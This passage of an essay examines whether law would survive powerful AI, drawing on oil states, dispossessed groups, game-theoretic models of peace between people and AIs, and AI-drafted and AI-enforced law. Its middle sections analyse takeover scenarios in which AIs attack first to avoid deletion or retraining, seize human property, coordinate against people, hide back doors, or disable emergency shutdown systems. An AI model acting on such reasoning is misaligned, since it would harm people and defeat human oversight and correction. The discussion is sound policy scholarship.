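### What oil wealth does to governments

Oil states offer the closest large-scale evidence, because a government that sells oil needs less from its taxpayers. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He suggested that this is because oil-rich governments can keep taxes low and buy support, they can spend more on repression, and their economies can grow without the education and new occupations that often lead people to demand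 a say in government.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They pointed out that countries with and without oil differ in many ways that are hard to measure. Saudi Arabia was not a democracy before it found oil, so its lack of democracy now does not show that oil was the cause. They followed each country over time, using data from as early as 1800, and found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income rose.

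Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that treating the long period as a whole hid a change. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil until the 1970s, when governments took over the industry. When Andersen and Ross separated the two periods, they found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely in the later period. This fits Weingast's reasoning, because the government's own income should matter, not how much oil the country has. But they divided the data after seeing the earlier result, which is less convincing than predicting the change in advance.

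The evidence that oil helps dictators stay in power is therefore fairly good. There is much less evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships, which is what people in rich democracies have to fear from AI. A study of Brazilian towns by Fernanda Brollo and colleagues (2013) helps a little, because it is closer to an experiment. Brazil's federal government gives more money to towns whose population is above certain thresholds. Towns just above a threshold had more corruption and less educated candidates for mayor than towns just below it. So money that doesn't come from local taxpayers can make elected governments worse, though these towns remained democracies.

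Norway is the usual counterexample. It found large oil reserves in 1969 and is still among the most democratic countries in the world. Before the oil money arrived, it already had a constitution (1814), universal suffrage (1913) and a competent civil service. Its governments put most of the oil money into a fund and normally spend only a small percentage of the fund each year. Norway is good evidence that strong institutions can survive a large income that citizens did not earn.

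Norway's example is weaker evidence about how a government that needs nobody would behave, because Norwegians still pay high taxes on their wages, do nearly all the country's work and serve in its army. In terms of Weingast's model, Norway's government has become richer, but the two groups of citizens can still remove it.

Venezuela was a democracy for four decades while it depended on oil, but ceased to be one under Hugo Chávez and his successor. In December 2002 managers and workers at the state oil company went on strike to force Chávez out. He dismissed about 18,000 of them and kept the oil flowing with contractors, soldiers and the employees who remained. The strikers had leverage because oil paid for the government, but they lost it once he could replace them.

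Oil is an imperfect guide to AI. Even the richest oil state needs people to serve in its army and police, and those people can overthrow it. AI could do those jobs, which would free a government from its citizens more completely than oil ever has. But oil comes from a few places that a government can seize. If capable AI runs on widely available computers, no government may be able to keep all of the income or power it brings.

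### Groups that lost their economic importance

Some groups have kept their rights long after other people stopped needing their work or property. Britain's landed aristocracy lost much of its income when grain prices fell from the 1870s. It kept its veto in the House of Lords until 1911, and most hereditary peers kept their seats until 1999. Its political power declined slowly, and courts continued to protect its estates. Those estates were safe partly because factory owners and bankers also wanted secure property, and could not easily have taken that security away from aristocrats alone.

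Retired people are a more encouraging example. Most of them do no paid work, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. Retired people vote in large numbers, and younger people support them because they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. In Weingast's terms, group A defends group B because A's members will one day belong to B. The owners of AI companies would not expect to end up among the people AI had replaced.

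The Cherokee nation's experience was much worse. In the eighteenth century, European powers and then the United States valued the Cherokee and their neighbours as military allies and trading partners. By the 1830s the United States no longer needed them, and settlers in Georgia wanted their land. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it, and no group with enough power was willing to defend it. In 1838 the army forced about 16,000 Cherokee to move west, and perhaps 4,000 died.

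Whether people keep their rights after losing their economic role seems to depend mostly on whether those who still have power rely on the same rules. There is some hope if AI companies and their owners live under the same property and criminal law as everyone else, but less if the law distinguishes between the two groups, as American law did between settlers and the Cherokee.

### Would institutions adapt?

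Some people expect AI to make it easier for governments to obey the law, because if it brings enormous wealth, respecting everyone's rights would cost them very little. A ruler who already has a million units of wealth gains little by taking 6 from each citizen. But citizens would then depend on the ruler's goodwill. On the thin definition, a ruler who could ignore the courts but chooses not to is not under the rule of law.

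AI could also help citizens notice abuses and organise against them. An AI system that reads every government contract could provide the public signal that citizens lack in Fearon's account. This would help a great deal while resistance can still succeed, because each group would be more confident that the other would join in. It would do little for people whose joint resistance can no longer harm the government.

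Ministers might also stay within the law if they think a law-abiding government will eventually replace theirs, since it could reverse their illegal acts and prosecute them. This restraint lasts only while they expect to leave office.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most thorough case for adaptation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what AI can do from how widely it is used, and argue that its use spreads as fast as people and organisations change. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, with the slowest adoption where mistakes are most dangerous. They also expect people to stay in control, and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI. On this view, governments would keep needing their citizens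 and would have time to adjust the law.

The argument is mainly about adoption, so better models alone do not refute it. Bullock and colleagues describe a case that supports it. A government department tried software for detecting fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged did not exist. The tax department was still slow and inconsistent in following up because it had no clear process for acting on the results.

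The argument is weaker for armies and police. A ruler who wants to escape legal limits needs only enough of the security forces to adopt AI, even if hospitals and accountants do not, and can order those forces to adopt it. Military rivalry would also push governments to adopt military AI faster than is prudent. Laws that keep people in command of weapons would help, but a ruler determined to break them would have a strong reason to repeal them first.

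Slow adoption would give people more time to adapt, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but what people could achieve in that time would depend on their bargaining power. Industrial countries eventually adapted to factories with safety laws, shorter working days and votes for workers, but they did so while employers needed workers who could strike and governments needed soldiers who could mutiny. People would have to secure similar protections against AI before it replaced too many workers and soldiers.

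## Would highly capable AI systems have reason to respect human law?

If AI freed a government or company from needing anyone else, people would still be in charge of it. But highly capable AI agents might also pursue their own goals, and they would then have to choose whether to obey laws written by much weaker people. Developers may manage to train them to obey the law for its own sake. The harder case is an AI system that obeys only when that serves its goals.

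### Hume and Hart on unequal power

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak that they could never make us "feel the effects of their resentment". He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would place no limits on us, and that they could own nothing except what we let them keep. In his view, rules of property exist because they are useful to those who follow them, and the strong gain nothing by following them when dealing with creatures who cannot retaliate. If AI systems become far more capable than people, we would be in the same position as Hume's weaker creatures.

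H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that no individual can dominate everyone else for long without help, because even the strongest person has to sleep, so everyone gains from a system in which all restrain themselves. An AI system running in a hundred data centres, however, does not sleep, and if someone destroys one copy, the others keep running.

This pessimistic argument depends on AI systems acting as a single group, like Hume's strong party. But there might be thousands of different systems, none able to dominate the rest. They would then have the reason Hart describes to want law among themselves, and that law might also protect people.

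The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2009 blog post, "Prefer Law to Values", that people living among vastly more capable robots would be like retirees choosing a foreign country to live in. Such retirees would ask whether goods were cheap and whether the authorities kept thieves in check, rather than study surveys of the residents' values. Likewise, he argued, if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that they applied to people, human savings could buy a comfortable life whatever the robots' values were.

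The argument depends on the same law covering both humans and AIs. Countries often have separate rules for foreigners. Thailand, for example, generally bars foreigners from owning land, and this doesn't make Thai landowners any less secure.

### A game between people and AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that self-interest could keep humans and AI systems at peace, but only if the law changes. At present, an AI system is its developer's property. The developer can delete or retrain it, and has good reason to do so if the system spends computing power on its own goals. If the system resists, the authorities will side with the developer. A system that can foresee this has a reason to attack first, targeting both the developer and everyone who might help the developer.

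In the model, people and AIs each choose whether to attack. For people, an attack means shutting AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. For AIs, it means anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals. In each cell below, the AIs' payoff comes first.

| What happens | AIs have no rights | AIs can own property, make contracts and sue |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 1,000 |
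| Only the AIs attack | 5,000 and 0 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Only people attack | 0 and 5,000 | 0 and 5,000 |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 and 3,000 | More than 5,000 each |

If AIs have no rights, they do better by attacking, whatever people do. Their payoff is 1,000 instead of 0 if people attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if people don't. People also do better by attacking, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000. Threatening the AIs with legal penalties would not help, because they already expect to be deleted.

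A right not to be deleted would help only in some versions of the game. Suppose a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 to people, and the law makes them treat obedient AIs well enough that 1,500 of it goes to the AIs. The AIs would get more by obeying than the 1,000 they get by fighting, and people would still get 3,500. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, no transfer would work. Giving the AIs more than 1,000 would leave people with less than 3,000, so people would do better to leave the AIs alone, which would again tempt the AIs to attack. AIs would also doubt that people would keep granting a right that took so much from them.

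A treaty not to fight would not help either, since after a successful attack nobody would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on small, ordinary contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, then make another deal the next day. In the model, each deal gives both sides a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 deals each has more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking. AIs would need property rights to keep what they earned, and a right to sue anyone who damaged it.

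The model ignores the fact that gains now are usually worth more than gains later. Salib and Goldstein write that including this would, in general, simply mean that more deals were needed, but with enough impatience no number of deals is enough. If each deal is worth δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth

3 / (1 − δ)

which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, an AI would have to value next year's gains at about 80 per cent or more of this year's, which seems reasonable. With one deal a year, the figure would be 99.94 per cent. The discount also has to cover the risk that the deals stop, perhaps because people vote to take the rights away.

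Peace also depends on trust, because mutual attack remains an equilibrium after AIs get rights. Let *V* be the value of trade and *q* the chance, as the AIs see it, that people will attack. Trading is better for the AIs only if

*q* < (*V* − 5,000) / (*V* − 4,000)

If trade is worth 5,001, just above the break-even point, the AIs will attack if they see even a 0.1 per cent risk that people do not mean to trade. They can tolerate a 50 per cent risk if trade is worth 6,000, and a 98 per cent risk if it is worth 50,000. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, to show that people do mean to trade.

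They also offer some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict, and in an experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases each side could still hurt the other.

### When people have little to threaten or sell

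The game applies to AIs with what Salib and Goldstein call moderate power. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first AIs to be considered for rights could already overpower humanity with little loss to themselves.

Their example of why war is wasteful can also show how protection fades before that point. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40 per cent. More generally, if AIs would win with probability *p* and the war would destroy a fraction *d* of resources, fear of war could protect at most a share 1 − *p*(1 − *d*) of the resources for people.

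| Chance that AIs win | Resources destroyed | Most that people could keep |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 99% | 20% | 21% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% |
| 100% | None | Nothing |

Hume's case is the one in which AIs are certain to win and suffer no damage. Two per cent of output could still be plenty, since if AI multiplied world output by 100, that share would be twice what the world produces today. But AIs could reduce the share further by improving their defences. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could prepare a system to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs more than people. That would keep *d* high, but it would also give AIs a strong reason to disable the system first.

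AI systems can trade with humans only if humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they would, because of comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by hiring others. In their example, Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees. She instead pays Betty, a slower accountant, $300 to do it.

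The analogy with Alice has a problem, because AIs can copy themselves and she cannot. If she could run a copy of herself for $10 an hour, having it do her tax return would cost $5, and Betty could charge no more than that. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs can make copies, but argue that a shortage of chips could limit AIs' work as time limits Alice's. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people do not need AI chips to live. If it were short of energy, which people do need, it would do better to let them "starve in the dark" and use the energy itself.

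Even a shortage of chips guarantees people only some wage, which may not be enough to live on. Suppose an AI could do an hour of server maintenance with chips, electricity and a robot that together cost 10 cents. Nobody would pay a person more than 10 cents for the same work, so someone who needed $20 a day for food would have to work 200 hours a day. Salib and Goldstein say people might keep some absolute advantages for a while, particularly in delicate physical work. They propose prolonging these advantages by forbidding AIs to improve at certain tasks that people do well. Such a rule would go against AIs' own interests, and enforcing it would require the kind of power over them that people might be losing.

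### Assadi's argument from the security of property

The most ambitious argument for AI rights would hold even if human work became worthless. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs that owned property would hesitate to rob people, because doing so would make every AI's property less safe. The proposal would let future AIs with stable goals earn wages and own land, shares and bonds. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs, and so has a commercial interest in continued AI development.

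Assadi asks why the other 49 American states do not seize Alaska, where property is worth about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing.

But an Ohioan has good reason to identify with an Alaskan, and it is less obvious that an AI would identify with a person. The interviewer Daniel Filan raised this in episode 48 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. He suggested that AIs could agree to rob only those who do nothing useful, which would keep every working AI safe. Assadi replied that newer models will eventually replace today's working AIs, which will then be living on their savings, just like the people. Even AIs that never expected to become obsolete might hold back, because the weaker AIs they hired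 could become frightened and refuse to work for the same wages.

Whether fear of setting a precedent would stop AIs from seizing human property depends on how much people own. Suppose people own a share *h* of everything, and the AIs divide it among themselves in proportion to what they already own. Each AI's wealth is multiplied by 1/(1 − *h*). If the seizure adds a chance *r* that the AI later loses everything in the same way, its expected wealth rises only if *r* is less than *h*. An added risk of 1 per cent is therefore enough to deter the AIs when people own 1 per cent of everything, but the risk must be at least 50 per cent when people own half. On this view, people would be safer once they were relatively poor, provided that AIs saw the seizure as a precedent.

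Assadi also thinks wages would give companies a stronger reason to make AIs trustworthy, since a developer would recover its training costs only if its AI chose to hand over some of its pay. Filan objected that a company able to train an AI to do that could train it to do anything else, and would not need property rights to keep it safe. Assadi's best reply is that later generations of AI may drift from the values people gave the first ones. Assadi guesses that the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement is 5 to 10 per cent with property rights in place, and perhaps twice that without them.

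### The conditions Assadi accepts

Assadi concedes that the argument fails if one AI system becomes stronger than everything else, because it would not need to worry about alarming others. This could happen if AI research by AI became self-accelerating. Assadi describes a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which progress explodes if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of software. Assadi reads recent data as suggesting about an even chance of that, but puts the probability of an explosion at only 5 to 10 per cent because it would have to happen with a fixed supply of chips and no new data from outside. Assadi last edited the post in January 2026. In November, Anthropic told investors that it expected future models to help double its pace of progress. Doubling the pace would fall well short of an explosion, but the forecast makes an estimate as low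 as 5 per cent harder to defend.

The argument also fails if AIs can coordinate perfectly. They could then agree to rob people and nobody else, and trust one another to stop there. Assadi doubts that AIs could coordinate this well, because even rational parties hide information and break promises. For example, AIs might jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one of them could hide a back door in it. This objection is persuasive for AIs with different designs and goals, but less so for copies of one model, which Salib and Goldstein note might act as a single decision-maker. If a million agents all ran on three companies' models, there might be only three parties to any bargain.

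Takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, also affects whether AIs would have reason to respect human law. Assadi expects AIs to be better than people at some tasks and worse at others for a long time, so they would join the existing economy and come to depend on its rules. AIs that developed separately and suddenly met human society would not depend on those rules.

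Finally, there must be no convenient dividing line between AIs and humans. If every AI were confident that a rule allowing the seizure of human property would never extend to AIs, the added risk *r* would be close to zero and AIs would gain from robbing humans. Assadi argues that denying AIs rights is the surest way to create that line, as slavery did between slaves and free people. In Haiti in 1804, the country's first ruler after its slave revolt ordered the killing of the French who remained.

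### What happened when owners lost their property

Assadi's clearest case of a failed attack on property is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The government nationalised industry, took grain from peasants and banned private trade. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. The policy did great damage, but Russia was also fighting a civil war under a foreign blockade, just after a world war. Output recovered once Lenin let peasants sell their grain again in 1921, but most of the fighting had also stopped by then. The comparison with AI is also imperfect because the Bolsheviks threatened almost everyone's property, whereas AIs might threaten only humans' property and leave that of other AIs alone.

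A decade later, Stalin's government took the peasants' land and livestock. Millions died in the famine that followed, yet heavy industry grew and the state became stronger. A government can therefore ruin a large part of its population and still gain by its own standards.

Alaska's history does not fit Assadi's use of it very well. In the 1950s a Tlingit clan sued the federal government for selling timber from land the clan claimed. The Supreme Court ruled in 1955 that the government owed the clan nothing, because Congress had never recognised its title as property. The ruling was only about Native titles, so white Alaskans had no reason to fear for their own. By 1971 oil companies wanted a pipeline that the unsettled claims were blocking, and Congress settled with Alaska Natives that year, granting them 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion.

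Assadi accepts that the United States robbed the Cherokee, but argues that it was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises and fought harder. This is partly true. The war to force the Seminole out of Florida lasted seven years and cost tens of millions of dollars. But the breach of faith did not alarm other landowners. Georgia had handed out Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery, and the winners' titles held.

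Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case of a rational total seizure, and thinks it was exceptional because the Tasmanians had no authorities with whom the British could negotiate. But the colonial governor employed George Augustus Robinson to negotiate with the surviving groups, and in the early 1830s Robinson persuaded most of them to move to Flinders Island, where many soon died. Assadi also says the Tasmanians died out, but thousands of Aboriginal Tasmanians today trace their descent to them. The settlers' land grants remained secure throughout.

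Assadi is right that most conquerors did not take everything. The Spanish made Aztec royals into nobles, Indian princes kept estates under British rule, and an adviser persuaded the Mongols not to turn northern China into pasture. But Assadi explains in the interview that the Spanish found Mexico easier to run through its existing rulers, and that the Mongols could tax Chinese farmers. The conquered kept property because they were useful, whereas Assadi's argument is supposed to hold even for people who are not.

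The hardest case for Assadi is Nazi Germany. In 1938 the government made Jews register their property, and it then forced them to sell their businesses and took much of the proceeds. As Fraenkel described, German courts meanwhile went on enforcing other people's contracts, and investors did not flee from property in general. Uganda's economy did shrink after Idi Amin expelled the country's Asians in 1972 and gave away their businesses, but the country had also lost the work of people who ran much of its trade. AIs that robbed people who no longer worked would not suffer that loss.

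These cases support a narrower claim than Assadi's. Attacks on everyone's property wreck economies, but attacks on the property of a clearly identifiable group often leave the attackers' own property safe. In an economy of AIs, humans would be among the easiest groups in history to identify.

### Who keeps the register

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that economists who model an AI economy usually assume that property rights are secure, even though power creates those rights. Owning a house or a share mostly means that a state or company keeps a record of it in a database, and that someone will use force to uphold that record. If AIs ran the land registry, the courts and the police, people would keep their property only as long as the AIs kept recording and enforcing their ownership.

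Assadi compares people to an ice cream seller on the beach who may not understand Amazon's corporate structure but whose cart Amazon does not steal. The comparison leaves out the police and the courts, which would stop Amazon and which Amazon does not control. It would be a fairer test if Amazon employed the police.

One could reply to Kulveit that AIs' own wealth would depend on the same database, so they would not want to corrupt it. That would help if tampering with one owner's entry always cast doubt on the rest. But a register that identifies owners makes it easy to single some of them out, as the German one did.

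Filan suggested another way to check whether fear of a precedent changes behaviour. Some people already expect AIs to overtake them, and by Assadi's reasoning they should treat weaker creatures well to set a good example. Filan's impression is that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. Assadi answered that pigs cannot understand or keep a bargain, and that AIs will be much more aware than people are today that something more capable is coming. Both differences are real, but people who expect to be overtaken are the only test case available now, and most of them seem to ignore the precedent.

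### Taxpayers and pensioners

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AIs might pay to support people, as American workers pay to support the old, because refusing would leave them worse off. He thinks it is naive to rely on every future AI loving humanity, and compares this to Peru trying to secure a deal with China by getting each Chinese leader to fall in love with Peru. Peru would do better to use rewards for keeping the deal and penalties for breaking it.

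Retired people are protected by their votes and by workers' expectation that they too will grow old. People might lack both protections among highly capable AIs. AIs could have a reason similar to the workers' if they expected to become obsolete, like the AIs Assadi describes, and to live on their own savings. Votes would protect people only if people still controlled governments.

Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually, whatever people do, because they will earn more and invest it. Suppose AIs start with 1 per cent of all wealth and reinvest enough for it to grow by 15 per cent a year, while people live partly on theirs, so it grows by 3 per cent. AIs would own half of all wealth after about 42 years and 90 per cent after about 62. Nobody would have broken a law, and people would by then be more than six times as rich as at the start. But they would depend on AIs to keep honouring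 their property claims, and would have much less to bargain with if the AIs stopped.

### Losing property without anyone breaking the law

Even if AIs obeyed the law perfectly, the law could still leave people worse off. Suppose a family owns a home on land worth $100,000 and pays a 2 per cent annual land tax, or $2,000. AI companies then want the area for data centres and solar farms, which raises the land's value to $10 million and the tax to $200,000 a year. A company that earns 10 per cent a year on such land can easily pay this, but the family has to sell because it only lives there and earns nothing from the land.

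The family gets $10 million, but if land everywhere has become a hundred times more expensive, the money buys only a similar plot with a similar tax bill. Owners with no other income who pay the tax by selling a little land each year will have lost half of it after about 34 years. A tax on energy use or raw materials could work the same way, and renters would get no windfall.

Such a tax could satisfy all eight of Fuller's principles. It would be general, public, clear and stable, and officials would apply it exactly as written. It could therefore meet the thin definition of the rule of law even if people could not afford to stay alive. It might also be popular with economists, who like land taxes because taxing land does not reduce its supply.

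Something similar happened to American Indians after the wars ended. From 1887, federal law divided much of the tribes' shared land into individual plots and opened the rest to settlers. Once an owner received full title to a plot, it became taxable, and many owners sold their land or lost it for unpaid taxes. By 1934, Indian landholdings had fallen from about 138 million acres to 48 million.

Debt can have the same effect. Thomas Jefferson's policy, which Assadi prefers to Andrew Jackson's, was to persuade Indians to take up modern farming and give up most of their land in what Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale". In a private letter of 1803, Jefferson said he would be glad to see influential Indians run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then "become willing to lop them off by a cession of lands". Two years later the Choctaw signed away about 4 million acres for roughly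 $50,000, of which $48,000 went to the merchants they owed. An AI that was much better than people at lending, bargaining and persuasion could acquire a great deal through contracts that courts would enforce.

Whether this happens depends largely on who writes the tax and contract laws. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights for AIs, and point out that foreign companies have secure contracts in countries where they cannot vote. But companies without votes still lobby, and AIs that owned most of the economy could do so far more effectively. Legislatures could exempt homes and a basic allowance of land and energy from tax, much as many American states protect part of a home's value from creditors. They would have to keep renewing that protection as the land under the homes became increasingly valuable to others.

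## Would law written, judged and enforced by AI still be the rule of law?

The thin definition of the rule of law requires public, general and stable rules that independent courts apply. It does not require legislators, judges or police officers to be human. AI might meet parts of the definition better than people do, because it can check a new rule against every existing one and apply rules consistently across thousands of cases. But it could also produce rules that change too fast for people to plan around, and whoever controlled the AI might control the drafting, judging and policing.

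### Laws that AI has already drafted

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law that spared residents the cost of replacing stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The United Arab Emirates has said it will use AI to draft national legislation, and the US transportation department reportedly intends to use it to draft regulations. Both were still plans when Kolt described them in early 2026.

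AI has also supplied text for judgments. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, recounts that Colin Birss, an English appeal judge, asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise an area of law and put the answer in his judgment. He already knew what the paragraph should say, so he could tell it was right. The councillors in Porto Alegre could likewise read a short law about water meters before they voted on it, but they could not have done so with a 2,000-page tax code that a model had written overnight.

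### Fuller's principles applied to AI-made law

Kolt tests AI-made law against several of Fuller's principles, and finds a way for it to fail each of them.

The rule of law requires stable laws, but AI could issue new rules faster than people can learn them. If an agency amended its rules 100 times a day, a citizen who spent five minutes on each amendment would need more than eight hours a day to keep up. An AI assistant could read the amendments and report the few that mattered. But people also need to plan around the law, and the assistant could not tell a shopkeeper about to sign a ten-year lease whether the shop would still be legal next year.

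Kolt also worries that AI judges might reason in a language that people cannot decipher. Most people today cannot understand the tax code unaided, but they can hire a lawyer who can, and a second lawyer to check the first. If no human understood the law, every check would have to come from another AI. Courts could require an AI judge to publish its reasons in plain English, but those reasons would be useful only if they had actually determined the result, which would be hard to verify.

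AI might also write laws that people cannot obey. Suppose an AI-run warehouse can watch for 10,000 different hazards at almost no cost. A court could reasonably call it careless for missing one, but a family shop could not meet the same standard. Legislators could set a lower standard for people, as courts already do for children. They could instead expect the shop to buy an AI monitor, but then people would have to pay an AI company to stay within the law.

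Rules that adjust to events in real time, which some online communities of AI agents already have, would lack generality and publicity. Kolt thinks they would be arbitrary power rather than law. A rule can also be general in form and still single someone out. In principle, 33 yes-or-no questions are enough to tell apart everyone on earth, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, so a rule with 33 conditions could apply to exactly one dissident without naming them. Human legislators have written tax breaks that fit a single company, and a journalist can usually work out which one, but the target of a formula that a machine had learned from data would be much harder to identify.

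Kolt accepts that AI could be more consistent than human lawmakers, and consistency is another of Fuller's principles. Most of the failures are avoidable. A legislature could limit how often rules change and pass only bills that its members understood, but it would lose much of the speed that made AI drafting attractive.

### The same few models everywhere

The best AI models are noticeably better than the rest, so Kolt expects agents throughout the legal system to run on a small number of them. The model that drafts a statute might also interpret it in court. Any bias or blind spot in that model would then appear at every stage, in what Kolt calls a "legal monoculture".

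Suppose a flaw in a new rule has a 10 per cent chance of getting past each of the drafter, the trial judge and the appeal court. If the three make independent mistakes, the flaw survives all three 0.1 per cent of the time. If they all rely on one model with one blind spot, it survives up to 10 per cent of the time, or up to a hundred times as often. Using models from different companies would help, though less than it might seem, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

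AI that makes law might make it for its own benefit. Kolt gives the example of an agent that drafts lenient cryptocurrency rules so that it and other agents can trade more freely. On a small scale, AI has already helped write rules that govern AI. Anthropic credits several Claude models as contributors to Claude's "constitution", the document that guides how the model behaves, and says they often wrote the first draft. The constitution is company policy, not law, and Anthropic's employees had the final say. Human legislators also write rules that bind themselves, but voters can remove them from office.

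### Perfect enforcement

Perfect enforcement means detecting and punishing every breach of a rule. It has never been possible, because police officers and inspectors can see only a small share of what people do. Kolt thinks AI agents could change this, for example by watching every traffic camera and issuing a ticket for each offence.

Enforcement by AI would seem to greatly improve congruence, the match between the law as written and the law as applied. It would also reduce some injustices, because police officers could no longer stop only the drivers they disliked, and rich people could not count on inspectors to ignore their violations.

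Legislators chose today's penalties expecting most offenders to escape. Suppose the fine for speeding is $200 and police catch one offence in 1,000. The expected cost of speeding once is 20 cents. If cameras catch every offence, it rises to $200, and a driver who briefly goes over the limit twice a day owes $146,000 a year. To keep the same deterrent, the fine would have to fall to 20 cents. Legislators would need to revise penalties across the statute book before they introduced such a system.

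Officials would also lose the chance to be lenient. A police officer can wave on a driver who is rushing a child to hospital. Programmers could write an exception for that case, but not for cases they didn't foresee.

Civil disobedience is harder still to replace. In December 1955 Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, began to boycott the city's segregated buses, and a car pool took them to work. A grand jury indicted nearly 90 boycotters under an old anti-boycott law, and police ticketed the drivers, but the car pool kept running. A state judge finally banned it on 13 November 1956, the same day that the US Supreme Court ruled against segregation on the buses. If the city could have enforced its laws instantly, the boycott might have collapsed within a week. Kolt argues more generally that people who challenge a law could suffer its penalties before any court had heard them.

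AI enforcement could either increase or prevent test cases, in which people break a law in order to challenge it. In June 1961 the Supreme Court declined to rule on Connecticut's ban on contraceptives because the state almost never enforced it. Estelle Griswold and a doctor, Lee Buxton, then opened a birth control clinic. The police arrested them, and in 1965 the Court struck the ban down. Punishing every breach would give courts more cases like Griswold's. The greater danger to test cases is technology that makes a breach impossible, such as a pharmacy system that blocks the sale of a banned drug, because nobody would have a conviction to appeal. Courts would then have to let people challenge a law without breaking it first.

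Kolt also worries about who would direct the enforcement. AI companies could tell their agents to ignore breaches that benefited their business, and an authoritarian government could use agents to silence its critics. A state that caught every speeding driver but no corrupt minister would have rule by law rather than the rule of law, however extensive its enforcement.

### The legal singularity and Superjustice

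The optimists start from what is wrong with law now. In 2016 Benjamin Alarie, a law professor at the University of Toronto, predicted a "legal singularity". According to Deakin and Markou's *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity* (2020), he expected more data and better pattern recognition to make the law "functionally complete". People might still dispute the facts, but once a court had established them, everyone would know their legal consequences. Alarie also expected the system to be "beyond the complete understanding of any person", which is close to what Kolt fears.

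Alarie developed the idea with Abdi Aidid in a 2023 book, *The Legal Singularity*. According to Markou's *Engineered Autopoiesis* (2026), they see uncertainty as a main source of injustice, because it makes legal advice expensive and lets powerful people exploit unclear rules. They offer their own software as evidence that machines can reduce this uncertainty. The software correctly predicted the outcome of more than 90 per cent of cases on the economic substance doctrine, which decided the Liberty Global dispute.

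With a tool like that, Liberty Global could have learned in 2018 that Project Soy would probably fail, and avoided eight years of argument. But an adviser could also use it to test thousands of schemes until one passed. Accuracy of 90 per cent is very good for advice but too low for final judgments, because one taxpayer in ten would get the wrong result.

A thought experiment described in The Living Library assumes an AI judge that works, called "Judge.AI". A citizen types in what they want to do, and Judge.AI tells them exactly how it would rule if the state prosecuted them for it. The law becomes perfectly predictable, and the machine replaces all judges and lawyers. The experiment challenges textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a statute rather than its purpose. If predictability is their only reason for being textualists, they have no grounds for objecting to Judge.AI.

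*Superjustice* (Alarie and Samuel Becher, 2026) is broader. As described in Solum (2026), in *Legal Theory Bookworm*, it presents justice as scarce, with backlogged courts and lawyers most people cannot afford, and proposes to make it abundant. AI would give everyone access to legal help, communities would govern more of their own affairs, and "personalized law" would adapt to individual circumstances.

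If AI set a personal speed limit for each driver, an experienced driver on an empty road might get 80 miles an hour, and a tired beginner in the rain might get 40. Both limits could come from one public formula that allowed everybody the same risk of a crash. That would arguably be fairer than a single limit, and still general in the sense that the same formula applied to everyone. But drivers could learn their own limit only from the machine, and could not easily tell whether it had treated them like everyone else.

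Alarie also runs Blue J, which sells legal AI, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *From legal scarcity to legal abundance*, he recalls critics who said that computers could never do what he predicted, and says that ChatGPT's arrival made many of their criticisms "seem quaint". He is right about those criticisms, but the better ones assume that the technology works.

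### Where the discretion goes

Deakin and Markou object that a legal judgment is an exercise of power, and that people accept it partly because they can dispute it. Their example is the line between employees and independent contractors, which determines who pays which taxes and who has rights at work. Economic and political struggles shaped that line over a long period. Software that sorted workers automatically would still embody a political choice, but the choice would be harder to see. Deakin and Markou think a "rule of technology" would replace the rule of law.

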